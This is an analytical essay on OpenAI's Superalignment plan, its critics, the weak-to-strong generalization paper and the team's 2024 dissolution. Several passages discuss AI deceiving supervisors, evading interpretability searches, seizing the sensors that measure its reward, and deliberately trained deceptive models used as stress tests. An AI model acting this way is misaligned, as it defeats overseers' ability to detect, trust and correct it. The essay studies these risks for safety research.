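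But planting a flaw can be easier than finding it. Someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product, while an equally clever person who sees only the product may never find them. A copy that lacks the original's notes could be in the second person's position, and then both the recognition test and the critiques would miss the flaw. In another comment in the thread, Leike said the thing to understand was this balance between attack and defense, and specifically whether a smart AI could get a malicious piece of work past a motivated human supervisor with a similarly smart AI assistant.

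Christiano was more worried than Leike about letting AI systems judge one another's actions by the results. He preferred to have supervisors evaluate a proposed action before anyone carried it out. He acknowledged that an AI limited to actions its supervisors understand will lose out to one allowed to use everything it knows, but that an AI rewarded for results may eventually get the highest reward by seizing control of the sensors or computers that measure them. Christiano thought neither problem was large yet, and that developers might get huge amounts of research out of AI before such a seizure became a serious risk.

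Leike expected checking the process to take more human time and make the AI less competitive. He wrote that this might be acceptable for alignment research, but he was more optimistic about AI assistants that report every problem they know of in another AI's work. Mowshowitz sided firmly with Christiano. He noted that people already supervise one another closely, even though this may waste much of the potential of the most capable employees.

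A participant in Dai's thread also observed that skeptics could stop a company only by persuading it, and asked whether OpenAI shouldn't have much stronger theoretical foundations before trying to build a human-level alignment researcher in four years. In December 2022 Leike had accepted that developers should have to show that each new system was sufficiently aligned, but he hadn't said they should have to show that the method would work before they built the system.

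### Keeping the tests separate from the training

OpenAI planned to train an automated researcher and then search it automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. Mowshowitz objected, much as Soares had, that developers who act on the results select for problems the search can't find. He argued that the more precisely they respond, the more they teach the model to get around the search.

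Leike recognized the danger and told Wiblin that training on a test makes it easy to pass. He replied to Mowshowitz that the damage depends on how much selection developers apply. Machine learning researchers had spent years choosing image recognition models by their scores on the same ImageNet test pictures, which had measurably inflated the scores, but the test was still useful. If a team trains a new model every day and keeps whatever settings make the interpretability researchers happiest, it leaks a lot of information about their tools into the training. If it can submit only one model a week and learns only whether the model passed, it leaks at most one bit a week.

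One bit a week can still be too much for a team that keeps trying until something passes. Suppose a misaligned model has a 5% chance of passing, independently of earlier attempts. The chance that at least one of $n$ misaligned models gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^n,$$

which is about 40% for ten weekly submissions and 93% for a year of them. Leike's advice was to treat a failure as a reason to go back through the training process, find the cause and fix it. This removes much of the problem, provided the team can find the cause and has time to look for it.

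Mowshowitz also expected AI to be worse than people at noticing new kinds of misalignment, even though it might become superhuman at detecting problems that resembled earlier ones. Leike asked whether he would at least agree that an AI should be good at finding problems that developers had trained it to plant, and said that evidence on this should come soon. Such evidence would show that a detector can find known kinds of problem, but Mowshowitz's objection was about new kinds.

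OpenAI wanted AI to critique answers because people may reward answers that merely sound right. Filan objected that people would also judge the critiques, so they might train an assistant to write criticisms that merely sound right, and then use that assistant to train another with the same fault. Leike called this a valid concern and one of the main things his team needed to figure out.

Some researchers test such methods by giving non-experts an AI assistant and then asking experts whether the non-experts reached the right answers. Leike saw limits to this test because alignment experts disagree so much and could be wrong. OpenAI had also tried a preliminary version in which people who couldn't program used an assistant to look for faults in code, but they didn't know what questions to ask.

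### Why train a misaligned model on purpose?

Leike thought the planned stress test would help with Filan's worry because it would show whether a deliberately deceptive model could get past his team's methods. The researchers would try to detect such a model but not repair it.

Filan asked how the team would keep the experiment from causing the harm they wanted to prevent. Leike said they wouldn't train a model to copy itself out of the company, because the model might become good at it. Instead, they would give it a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain phrase or running a command that did nothing. He compared this to a test of a building's security in which the tester only has to get inside and shake your hand.

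The main result would be how much help the model needed. A liar who contradicts herself, or admits the lie when asked, is easy to catch. Leike thought it was hard to lie consistently through every kind of test, and he wanted scalable oversight, interpretability and generalization research to make it harder. The more hints researchers had to give a model before it could pass, the further current models probably were from being able to deceive them on their own.

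This is a good reason to run the experiment, and it answers the objection that training such a model is simply reckless. It doesn't fully answer Mowshowitz's objection that the stress test addressed the wrong threat. He wanted methods to detect misalignment that nobody had deliberately trained, in forms nobody expected, in systems smarter than their supervisors. A model that researchers make deceptive may lie in ways they already know how to look for. They could also fail to produce a convincing liar, either because their models weren't good enough at lying or because they didn't know how to train one.

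Mowshowitz approved of such tests on systems that weren't yet dangerous, but worried that developers wouldn't know when they had begun testing dangerous ones. Leike replied that people would have to solve this problem soon anyway, and that every AI company would want its competitors to run such tests. He didn't say in that reply how to solve it.

### How would OpenAI know it was failing?

Yudkowsky asked on Twitter, "How will you tell if you're failing, or not making progress fast enough?" Leike replied that the team could measure progress on separate parts of its program, such as scalable oversight, and see how well the alignment of GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, went. He said it would also closely watch how quickly AI was improving.

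Mowshowitz thought the comparison with capabilities made sense, but called the second answer "fatal" if it meant judging superalignment by the alignment of current models. OpenAI had started the project because methods that work on current models won't scale to much smarter ones, so success with GPT-5 might show very little. A method that would eventually work might also fail on GPT-5 because the model wasn't yet capable enough to use it.

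Leike agreed that aligning GPT-5 better would not by itself solve the alignment of superintelligence. But the project's immediate target was a human-level automated researcher, and its techniques had to start working on some earlier model. He thought GPT-5 was a good candidate. This defense is reasonable if OpenAI treats the result on GPT-5 mainly as a possible warning. Failure would have been a bad sign for most of the plan's methods, but success would not have shown whether they would work on a model that could deceive its evaluators.

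Few of the critics Mowshowitz quoted paid much attention to the four-year deadline. Mowshowitz liked the ambition and said that if the work took six years, the deadline might be why it didn't take seven. Leike told Wiblin that four years was a compromise, because nobody knew how much time there would be and he wanted a goal the team could still meet. He gave Filan a rough schedule. By mid-2025 the team should have a good idea of which techniques would align the automated researcher, leaving mostly engineering. By mid-2026 it should have nearly finished that system, and the last year would go to aligning superintelligence.

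The schedule also depended on AI becoming capable enough to help with alignment research. The team had tried hard to use GPT-4 for this, but it wasn't smart enough to be much use. If models were still too weak in 2027, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If superintelligence seemed likely to arrive sooner, the team would have to change its plans.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the idea of a deadline for another reason. He wrote that engineers don't solve the safety of jet engines or cars once and for all, but keep refining them. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, strongly agreed that there was no single alignment problem to solve, and added that people could still misuse an aligned AI to do catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz also accepted much of this, but thought LeCun was too willing to wait until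 dangerous systems existed before refining them.

When Leike announced the team, he wrote that alignment is fundamentally a machine learning problem. Mowshowitz answered that it draws on many disciplines and also needs people with other skills. Leike replied that his statement had been too strong and that he regretted it, though he still thought some of the hardest parts were machine learning problems. He told Filan that the team covered only the technical task of aligning an AI with a given set of values, and that others would have to decide what those values should be and how to prevent misuse.

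Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the project a 15% chance of success. Leike said that the market was about success within four years, which was a harder test than whether the plan would ever work. He gave some version of the plan an 85% chance of aligning superintelligence, up from perhaps 60% a year earlier. Mowshowitz bet against success in the market but wrote that a real 15% chance would be "amazingly great" if failure was graceful and taught people something.

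He was more afraid of a failure that OpenAI mistook for success. If the team had a 15% chance of solving the problem and mistook one in ten of its failures for success, it would announce a real solution 15% of the time and a false one 8.5% of the time, so more than a third of its announcements would be wrong. OpenAI had said that its evidence would have to convince the wider research community. Leike went further, telling Filan that someone independent of the company should assess the result, because it's so easy to convince yourself of something you have an incentive to believe.

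Neither safeguard settled what OpenAI would do if the team failed. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, demanded a binding commitment to abandon capabilities research if the team missed its deadline. Mowshowitz would have welcomed a commitment to halt such work beyond some threshold. But he thought OpenAI's announcement already implied that it wouldn't build a superintelligence it couldn't align, and he feared that a binding rule would give people one more reason to convince themselves that the team had succeeded. When Filan asked what would happen if the team failed, Leike said OpenAI would have to tell the public that it had missed the goal, and might then look for more time or change its approach. He acknowledged that this was "a pretty high-level answer".

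Mowshowitz also doubted that a company's own interests would make it careful enough. In 2022 Leike had argued that every developer of AGI has an incentive to align it. Mowshowitz replied that the first company to build AGI collects the rewards, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If a company expected to gain \$100 billion from releasing a system and would bear only 1% of a \$20 trillion loss in a catastrophe, it would release the system whenever it thought the chance of that loss was below 50%. If it counted everyone's losses, it should release the system only if the chance was below 0.5%.

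Leike himself described a version of this danger to Filan. He didn't think anyone would deploy a system that everyone agreed was misaligned. He was more worried about a system that was probably fine but still concerned a few experts, when releasing it would make a billion dollars a week. The company might wait one week, then another, while the experts' tests remained inconclusive and the pressure to release grew. He wanted to become very good at measuring alignment, because clear measurements would shorten the argument. He didn't say who at OpenAI would decide if the measurements were unclear.

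## What did the Superalignment team produce, and why did it end?

Leike had told critics that his team would rely mainly on scalable oversight, with help from research on how models generalize. The team's first paper, released on 14 December 2023, was about generalization. The researchers wanted to know whether a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's judgments copies the supervisor's mistakes or does better. OpenAI dissolved the team five months later.

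### A small model teaches a large one

Nobody can yet test how well people supervise a model much smarter than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. Their language models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much compute in pretraining as the smallest. For each task, they did three things:

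1. They trained the small model on correct answers, for example on whether a proposed answer to a science question was right. The small model then labeled new examples and got some of them wrong.
2. They trained the large model, called the student, on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, shows how well the large model can do the task.

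They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In a side experiment on image recognition, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that got 56.6% of the test images right. A student built on a stronger vision model scored 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct ones, so it recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points in the gap, or about 58%. A second student scored higher with AlexNet's labels, at 64.2%, but its PGR was only about 42% because it could reach 74.9% with correct labels.

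A student model can beat its supervisor because it learned a lot in pretraining, and the supervisor's labels may only need to show it which task to do. How much better it does depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels, because random errors contain no pattern to learn. Students hardly improved on a supervisor whose errors they could easily imitate.

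### Good on quizzes, poor on preferences

The main experiments covered chess puzzles, 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, and the data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. On the reward-model data, the model had to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even across very large gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
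| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Going through models of intermediate size |
| ChatGPT preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the ratings |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the result most relevant to OpenAI's plan, on reward modeling, was the weakest. RLHF depends on a reward model, and comparing two open-ended answers, as that model does, is closer to judging research than answering a quiz question is. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model did without extra training.

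The best results on language questions came from changing what the student was trying to match. Instead of the weak label alone, the target became a mixture:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{weak}} + \alpha\,\hat{y}_{\text{student}}.$$

Here $y_{\text{weak}}$ is the supervisor's probability that an answer is correct, and $\hat{y}_{\text{student}}$ is the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ rises early in training to at most 0.75. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, but the student's prediction rounds to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1$, or about 0.83, so the student is trained to rate the answer as probably correct even though the supervisor rated it as probably incorrect.

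With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The method helps when the student model knows more than its supervisor and has no incentive to hide it. If a model were deceptive, the method would give its answers more weight than people's. The version that worked best also rounded the student's verdicts so that half of each batch counted as correct. That suits balanced sets of yes-or-no questions, but not a set of research proposals in which most may be wrong.

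Burns and colleagues also tried a small version of the loop in OpenAI's 2022 plan. A small model labeled examples for a slightly larger one, which labeled examples for the next, with two intermediate models between the smallest and the largest. On chess, several small steps worked better than one big one. The gain on language questions was small in early tests, and there was none on ChatGPT preferences. The experiment tested only whether models can pass on good labels, and not whether each model can find better ways of aligning the next, which the plan also requires.

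### What the analogy leaves out

In 2022 critics had asked OpenAI to state its assumptions, and Burns and colleagues did so at length. They worried most that a future model trained on people's judgments might learn to repeat those judgments rather than report what it knows. Such a model will have read a great deal of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say. The large models in the experiment had no similar practice at imitating the small models that supervised them, and larger models copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes.

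The researchers tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, so the student could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence method. Real supervision of a superhuman model would probably fall somewhere between this test and the main experiments, but nobody knows where.

The language results may also look better than they should because the students had already seen people do similar tasks in their pretraining data. When the researchers showed the largest models five correctly answered examples, with no further training, the models did about as well on many tasks as they did after training on correct labels. One reader took this to mean that knowledge leaked from pretraining explained much of the students' performance. No model will have seen people doing superhuman alignment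 research, so knowledge of how to do it may be much harder to elicit. The image experiment partly answers this objection, since its students recovered about half of the gap even though they had never seen a picture's label before AlexNet supplied one.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues described the method as one way to align the first automated researcher in Leike and Sutskever's plan, alongside human feedback and scalable oversight. They assumed that pretrained models would not be deceptive before further training, and that moderately superhuman models would exist for long enough to finish the work before more powerful ones arrived. They also assumed that people could align the automated researcher without first settling hard questions about human values. They didn't think these assumptions were true by default, and wanted to test them or make them true. One reader doubted the assumption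 about values, because the automated researcher would probably have to answer those questions eventually.

### Reception, and the rest of the output

ICML, a major machine learning conference, chose the paper for an oral presentation, according to coauthor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote on his blog that he was excited and proud of the results. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, described the experiments as getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. That overstates the work, in which the researchers measured how accurately the stronger models answered questions, not whether anyone could stop them from misbehaving. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and didn't recommend using them in products.

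Later work has not solved the problem of open-ended judgments, on which Leike still saw little progress in January 2026. When Claude Sonnet 5 helped align a somewhat stronger model, it could check each attempt against an alignment audit, whereas the small models in 2023 had only their own judgment.

OpenAI released code with the paper so that other researchers could run similar experiments. It also announced \$10 million in grants for graduate students, academics and others working on aligning superhuman AI. The team had also planned to offer prizes. According to a note on the transcript of a talk by Collin Burns, the paper's first author, OpenAI moved the prize money, more than \$2 million, to the grants program. The grants paid for work outside the company, so they didn't depend on the team's access to chips.

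### May 2024

By the time the paper appeared, the team had effectively lost Sutskever, one of its two leaders. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to fire Sam Altman and told him the news. Most of the pressure to reverse the decision came from the staff, and Sutskever soon wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it. OpenAI rehired Altman, and Sutskever left the board. Kahn's unnamed sources said that Sutskever never went back to work and had no role in directing the team after Thanksgiving, though other reports had said that he was still helping to lead it remotely.

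On Tuesday, 14 May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI after almost a decade. He wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike announced his departure immediately afterwards in a post that read simply "I resigned," Fortune reported the next morning.

Leike explained his resignation on Friday, 17 May, in a series of posts reported by Goldman and Kahn (2024) in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that they had reached a breaking point. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He ended by asking the remaining employees to make the cultural change he thought OpenAI needed.

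His complaint covered more than his own team. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his list of subjects he thought deserved more of the company's attention, including security, monitoring, confidentiality, alignment and effects on society. He worried that OpenAI wasn't on course to get these right for its next generations of models. He also wrote that for several months his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute, which made its research harder and harder.

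The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the members more fully into its other research, according to NE Herald's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models* (2024). About 25 people remained, and Kahn reports that OpenAI told them it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied on Saturday, thanking Leike and agreeing that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as its models became more capable. They wrote that they didn't yet know when new models would meet the company's safety standard, and that delaying releases to meet it would be acceptable. Kahn read the rest of their reply as a shift in emphasis, away from finding ways to make future, more powerful models safe and towards testing the models then in development. As Axios and Kahn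 reported it, the reply didn't address Leike's complaint about compute.

There is a reasonable case for spreading alignment researchers across a company, because they can influence a model while others build it and don't have to persuade another department to adopt their methods. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to this view but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. However, a researcher on a product team may have to work on the next release. A separate team can spend its time on systems that don't exist yet, which was Superalignment's purpose.

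### What happened to the 20%?

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn reported that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it promised in July 2023. He cited about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work. They said the team got far less than 20% through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests.

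The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that chief technology officer Mira Murati and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. One source said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said the trouble got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, and some blamed the loss of Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share of compute. But another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that is right, the board crisis can't be the whole explanation.

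Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because some feared for their jobs and others feared losing equity. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticized the company. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Readers can't check who the sources were or whether they had seen the company's full compute budget. Leike confirmed in signed posts that the team was sometimes short of compute, but he gave no figure and didn't say OpenAI had broken its promise.

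In April 2026, Tech Brew summarized a New Yorker investigation which reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. If OpenAI had spread the promised 20% evenly over four years, the team would have received 5% a year, or a little over 4% by the time it ended. The reported figure is less than half of that, assuming both percentages refer to the same total.

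OpenAI could have technically kept its promise by starting slowly, with 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ruled out such a schedule. Other teams could also use some of the compute, so a small budget for Leike's team doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. But the company has not published an account of who else used the compute for aligning superintelligence, and it dissolved the team long before the fourth year.

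In a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), five US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon answered in a signed letter on 31 July. OpenAI said it would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% to "safety-related research over multiple years", BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. In a 1 August post reproduced by NDTV (2024), Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to safety efforts "across the entire company".

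Both men presented this as the promise OpenAI had already made, but the 2024 wording covers much more than aligning superintelligence. OpenAI could also count work on making its current chatbot refuse dangerous requests, which it needed to do anyway to sell the product. Neither man said how much compute OpenAI had used so far. Altman also didn't mention that the original promise covered only compute secured by July 2023. If he meant 20% of everything OpenAI would own, he was promising more compute than before, but for a much wider range of work.

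### Where the people and the work went

Before the end of May, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee led by Altman. Fortune (2024) described it as a new team with the same charge as Superalignment, but its job was to advise on critical safety and security decisions across the company's projects, not to develop alignment methods. A committee can decide whether to release a model, which Superalignment never had the authority to do, but it needs other people to develop the methods.

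Some of the team's members stayed at OpenAI but changed subjects. Pavel Izmailov, a lead author on the weak-to-strong paper, moved to research on reasoning, according to his biography on OpenAI's site. Many others left. Fortune (2024) reported that Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu were among those who had left by late August. OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information before the team's leaders, Leike and Sutskever, resigned. In all, six of the paper's twelve authors had left.

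John Schulman had left too, so none of the three people who wrote OpenAI's August 2022 plan still worked there two years later. People outside the Superalignment team also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly.

Leike continued the project at Anthropic, where his goal in 2026 was still close to the one he had set for Superalignment. By then he had models that could do much of the engineering, which GPT-4 could not do in 2023.

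According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation, OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams by April 2026. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes" didn't match much of traditional AI safety, though he said OpenAI would still run safety projects or "safety-adjacent" ones. When the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." This doesn't prove that nobody at OpenAI was doing such research, and the company's September 2026 figures on work by AI agents still included alignment research. But by then its automated researcher was meant for AI research in general, and OpenAI had no separate team committed to aligning superintelligence by 2027.

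## Did the team's end count against the plan?

OpenAI gave the Superalignment team four years and dissolved it after ten months. The team's end might support any of four claims, which need different evidence:

- The method cannot work, because AI systems can't do the research safely or people can't judge it well enough.
- Nobody tried the method properly, so people still don't know whether it works.
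- OpenAI was not willing to fund it.
- No company would fund it while competing with others to build AGI.

Most people who commented in May 2024 drew conclusions about OpenAI, and a few about AI companies in general. The best-known critics of the method had rejected it well before the team ended.

### What Mowshowitz, Leike and Altman said

In *OpenAI: Exodus*, published on 20 May 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of reactions and added his own, which were mostly about the company. He wrote that OpenAI had not kept its promise of compute and called this "a very bad sign". If only Sutskever and Leike had left, he could have attributed their departures to the fight over Altman's job, or to Sutskever having an exciting new project and taking Leike with him. But he counted seven departures among safety staff in six months, and OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to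 criticize it. His follow-up, *OpenAI: Fallout*, opened with "It's worse than we knew" and dealt with those agreements.

Mowshowitz still doubted the method, as he had since *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, but he didn't cite the team's end as a reason. He didn't expect ideas like weak-to-strong generalization to work with "GPT-9", his name for some far more capable future model. But he thought they would probably be very useful for GPT-5, so he criticized OpenAI for breaking up the team.

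Leike defended the research in his resignation posts. He listed his team's achievements, including InstructGPT, scalable oversight of language models and weak-to-strong generalization, and promised that more exciting work would come out soon. He had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this research, but by May 2024 he no longer thought so. He had designed much of the plan, so he had an obvious reason to blame something else for the team's end, but he also moved to Anthropic and kept working towards nearly the same goal.

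OpenAI's leaders had the opposite incentive, since they could have answered Leike by saying that his approach wasn't working. Instead, Altman and Brockman named scalable oversight among the hard problems OpenAI still had to solve, and promised to keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales".

The journalist Timothy Lee, who wasn't worried about existential risk, asked whether Altman had decided that AI wasn't dangerous, or thought it was dangerous but that the team had taken the wrong approach or been managed badly. He also asked whether Altman would put the team's resources into a new effort. Altman and Brockman didn't answer these questions in their statement. If Altman had said that the approach was wrong, that would have been some evidence against the method, because he had access to results that outsiders hadn't seen.

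### What former staff could say

William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and replied "no comment" when asked why. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's resignation had shocked him and others, and that he admired both of the team's leaders tremendously. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, told Fortune that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August, after what he described as a slow and steady exodus.

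Nobody blames the research in these statements. Normally that would be mild evidence that the research was going reasonably well, but OpenAI's exit agreements make the lack of criticism hard to interpret. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who revealed the agreements, wrote that a former employee might break one just by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public paper was low-quality. Someone who left the team believing that weak-to-strong generalization was a dead end could have lost a lot of money by saying so. The people who spoke to reporters anonymously could be more candid, and they complained about compute and Altman.

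### Critics who didn't need the news

Thane Ruthenis welcomed the resignations. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, he called Superalignment "safety-washing and virtue signaling". He had briefly hoped in 2023 that the company was serious, "even if its model of the problem was broken". In the LessWrong discussion *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, he added that Superalignment was exactly the approach he would expect from a company that only cared about appearances. Ruthenis was using his low opinion of the method as evidence about the company, without treating the team's end as evidence against the method.

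Another commenter, Gallabytes, called superalignment and weak-to-strong generalization "terrible frames for how to control neural systems" and was happy for OpenAI to spend the resources on something else. Yann LeCun thought the team's sense of urgency showed a distorted view of reality. He compared it to demanding, in 1925, urgent work on how to control airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Neither objection depends on how OpenAI treated the team.

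In 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, for reasons that would apply just as well to a team with unlimited chips. They returned to the subject in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The online *Resources for Chapter 11* ("An Alchemy, Not a Science") lists "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" among the questions the chapter answers, but doesn't connect it to the Superalignment team. According to Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies are building software they don't understand. If they are right, OpenAI could have failed even if it had kept its promise in full.

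*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, also from 2025, gives another reason that doesn't depend on what happened at OpenAI. Bootstrapping means using AI to help align more capable AI. The essay argues that a company with this plan admits it can't solve the problem itself. It also argues that the company doesn't know how hard the problem is and intends to rely on a technique nobody has ever used.

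A forecast that fell after the resignations may not reflect a lower opinion of the method. That week, forecasters on Metaculus gave OpenAI a 3% chance of announcing by the end of June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, down 2%. To make that announcement, OpenAI needed a method that could work in time, and it had to carry the method out. Suppose forecasters had put the chance that the method could work in time at 10%, and the chance that OpenAI would then carry it out at 50%, which gives 5% overall. Lowering the second figure to 30% would reduce the overall chance to 3% without anyone changing their mind about the method.

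### How much the news should change

An example with invented probabilities shows why the same events can say a lot about OpenAI and little about its method. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the method is sound. She guesses that OpenAI had a 30% chance of dissolving the team early if the method was sound and a 40% chance if it wasn't, because disappointing results make a team easier to close. By Bayes' rule, her belief after the team's end should be

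$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{dissolved}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.43.$$

She also thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI was committed to the project. She guesses that the team had a 10% chance of running badly short of compute if the company was committed and a 70% chance if it wasn't. After sources tell Fortune about the shortage, her belief should be

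$$P(\text{committed} \mid \text{shortage}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = 0.125.$$

Her confidence in the method falls by about 7 percentage points, and her confidence in the company falls by 37.5. The second drop is larger because the shortage was seven times as likely if the company lacked commitment as if it was committed, while the team's end was only a third more likely if the method was unsound than if it was sound.

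Someone who knew more about OpenAI might choose other figures. If its leaders closed teams mainly for poor results, the chance of the team closing early might be 10% if its method was sound and 40% if it was unsound. Confidence in the method would then fall from 50% to 20%. But the available evidence points to other causes. One of Fortune's sources said that the team had been short of compute from the start, before it had any results.

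The second calculation also depends heavily on the figures chosen. Chips were scarce, so even a committed company might have struggled to supply the team. If such a company had a 40% chance of leaving the team short, confidence in OpenAI's commitment would fall only to about 36%. OpenAI would still have to explain why it promised compute it couldn't spare.

The safety departures should likewise be compared with those of other senior people at OpenAI before anyone treats them as alarming. Mowshowitz asked three chatbots to name the most important people in OpenAI's work on AGI safety, past or present, and found that on average over 70% of them had left. When a commenter asked one of the chatbots about AGI capabilities instead, 60% of the people it named had left too. Both figures are crude evidence because they come from chatbots' lists.

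The claim that nobody tried the method is partly true. OpenAI never had an automated alignment researcher to test, and by Leike's schedule even a fully funded team would not have had a final answer by May 2024. The team had planned to take four years and ended after ten months, which led James Campbell to joke that it must have solved superalignment already.

Researchers did test some parts of the method. Weak-to-strong generalization worked poorly on ChatGPT preference data, which counts against the method more directly than the team's closure does, because the method has to extend this kind of judgment to stronger models.

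### A forecast from March 2023

Four months before OpenAI announced the team, a critic described what might go wrong inside a company even if the method worked. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, posted on LessWrong in March 2023, assumed that weaker AI could help people align stronger AI and asked what a company would have to do to do this safely. OpenAI's 2022 plan was one of its examples.

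The author thought such plans contained an assumption that companies rarely stated. Before each increase in its AI's capabilities, a company's leaders have to ask whether the next system is safe to run, and they must be willing to pause the project indefinitely if they aren't satisfied. Everyone with power, including engineers who could take their ideas to a competitor, has to treat being ready to stop as one of their main responsibilities. The author wrote that if a team lacks this readiness, its plan is in effect to "build AGI and cause a catastrophic outcome".

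People at AI companies agreed that this would be difficult, but the author thought they felt too little urgency. They seemed to want it among their top seven priorities, and the author thought it had to be in the top three. The author cited a group of Iowa hospitals that claimed to have greatly reduced serious accidents after about eight years of changing its management and culture. OpenAI gave itself four years for all of Superalignment, and hospitals have the advantage of finding out fairly quickly when they have harmed a patient.

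The author had also spoken to someone who used to work in a biology laboratory, who said that workers there generally did as little safety work as they could get away with and that the laboratory's leaders argued for the lowest safety category they could justify. The author expected AI companies to face the same temptation, since careful work is slower and more annoying.

| What the author expected | What had happened by the end of May 2024 |
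|---|---|
| A company might set up a careful project and let its other teams press ahead regardless | Leike said safety had come second to products, and leaders refused his team's requests for chips |
| Whoever is in charge of the safety culture needs the chief executive's clear backing | Sutskever had voted to fire the chief executive, and the team lost its most influential leader |
| Capabilities researchers might quit if the company paused | OpenAI had not paused, and safety researchers quit |
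| A company would struggle to notice when it should pause, and then to do it | The team ended before this came up |

The first two rows match well, but the forecast was not very precise. The author gave no dates or probabilities, and companies often neglect long-term research in favor of products. The author also worried mainly about a later stage, when a company has to stop because its next system might be dangerous.

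OpenAI failed to give a fifth of its chips to safety, which is much easier than stopping development indefinitely. A company that gives up a fifth of its chips can still build products with the rest, but one that stops may lose its lead, its staff and much of its income. If a company won't make the smaller sacrifice, there is less reason to expect it to make the larger one. This makes the forecast look somewhat too optimistic about how far a company would get before it ran into trouble.

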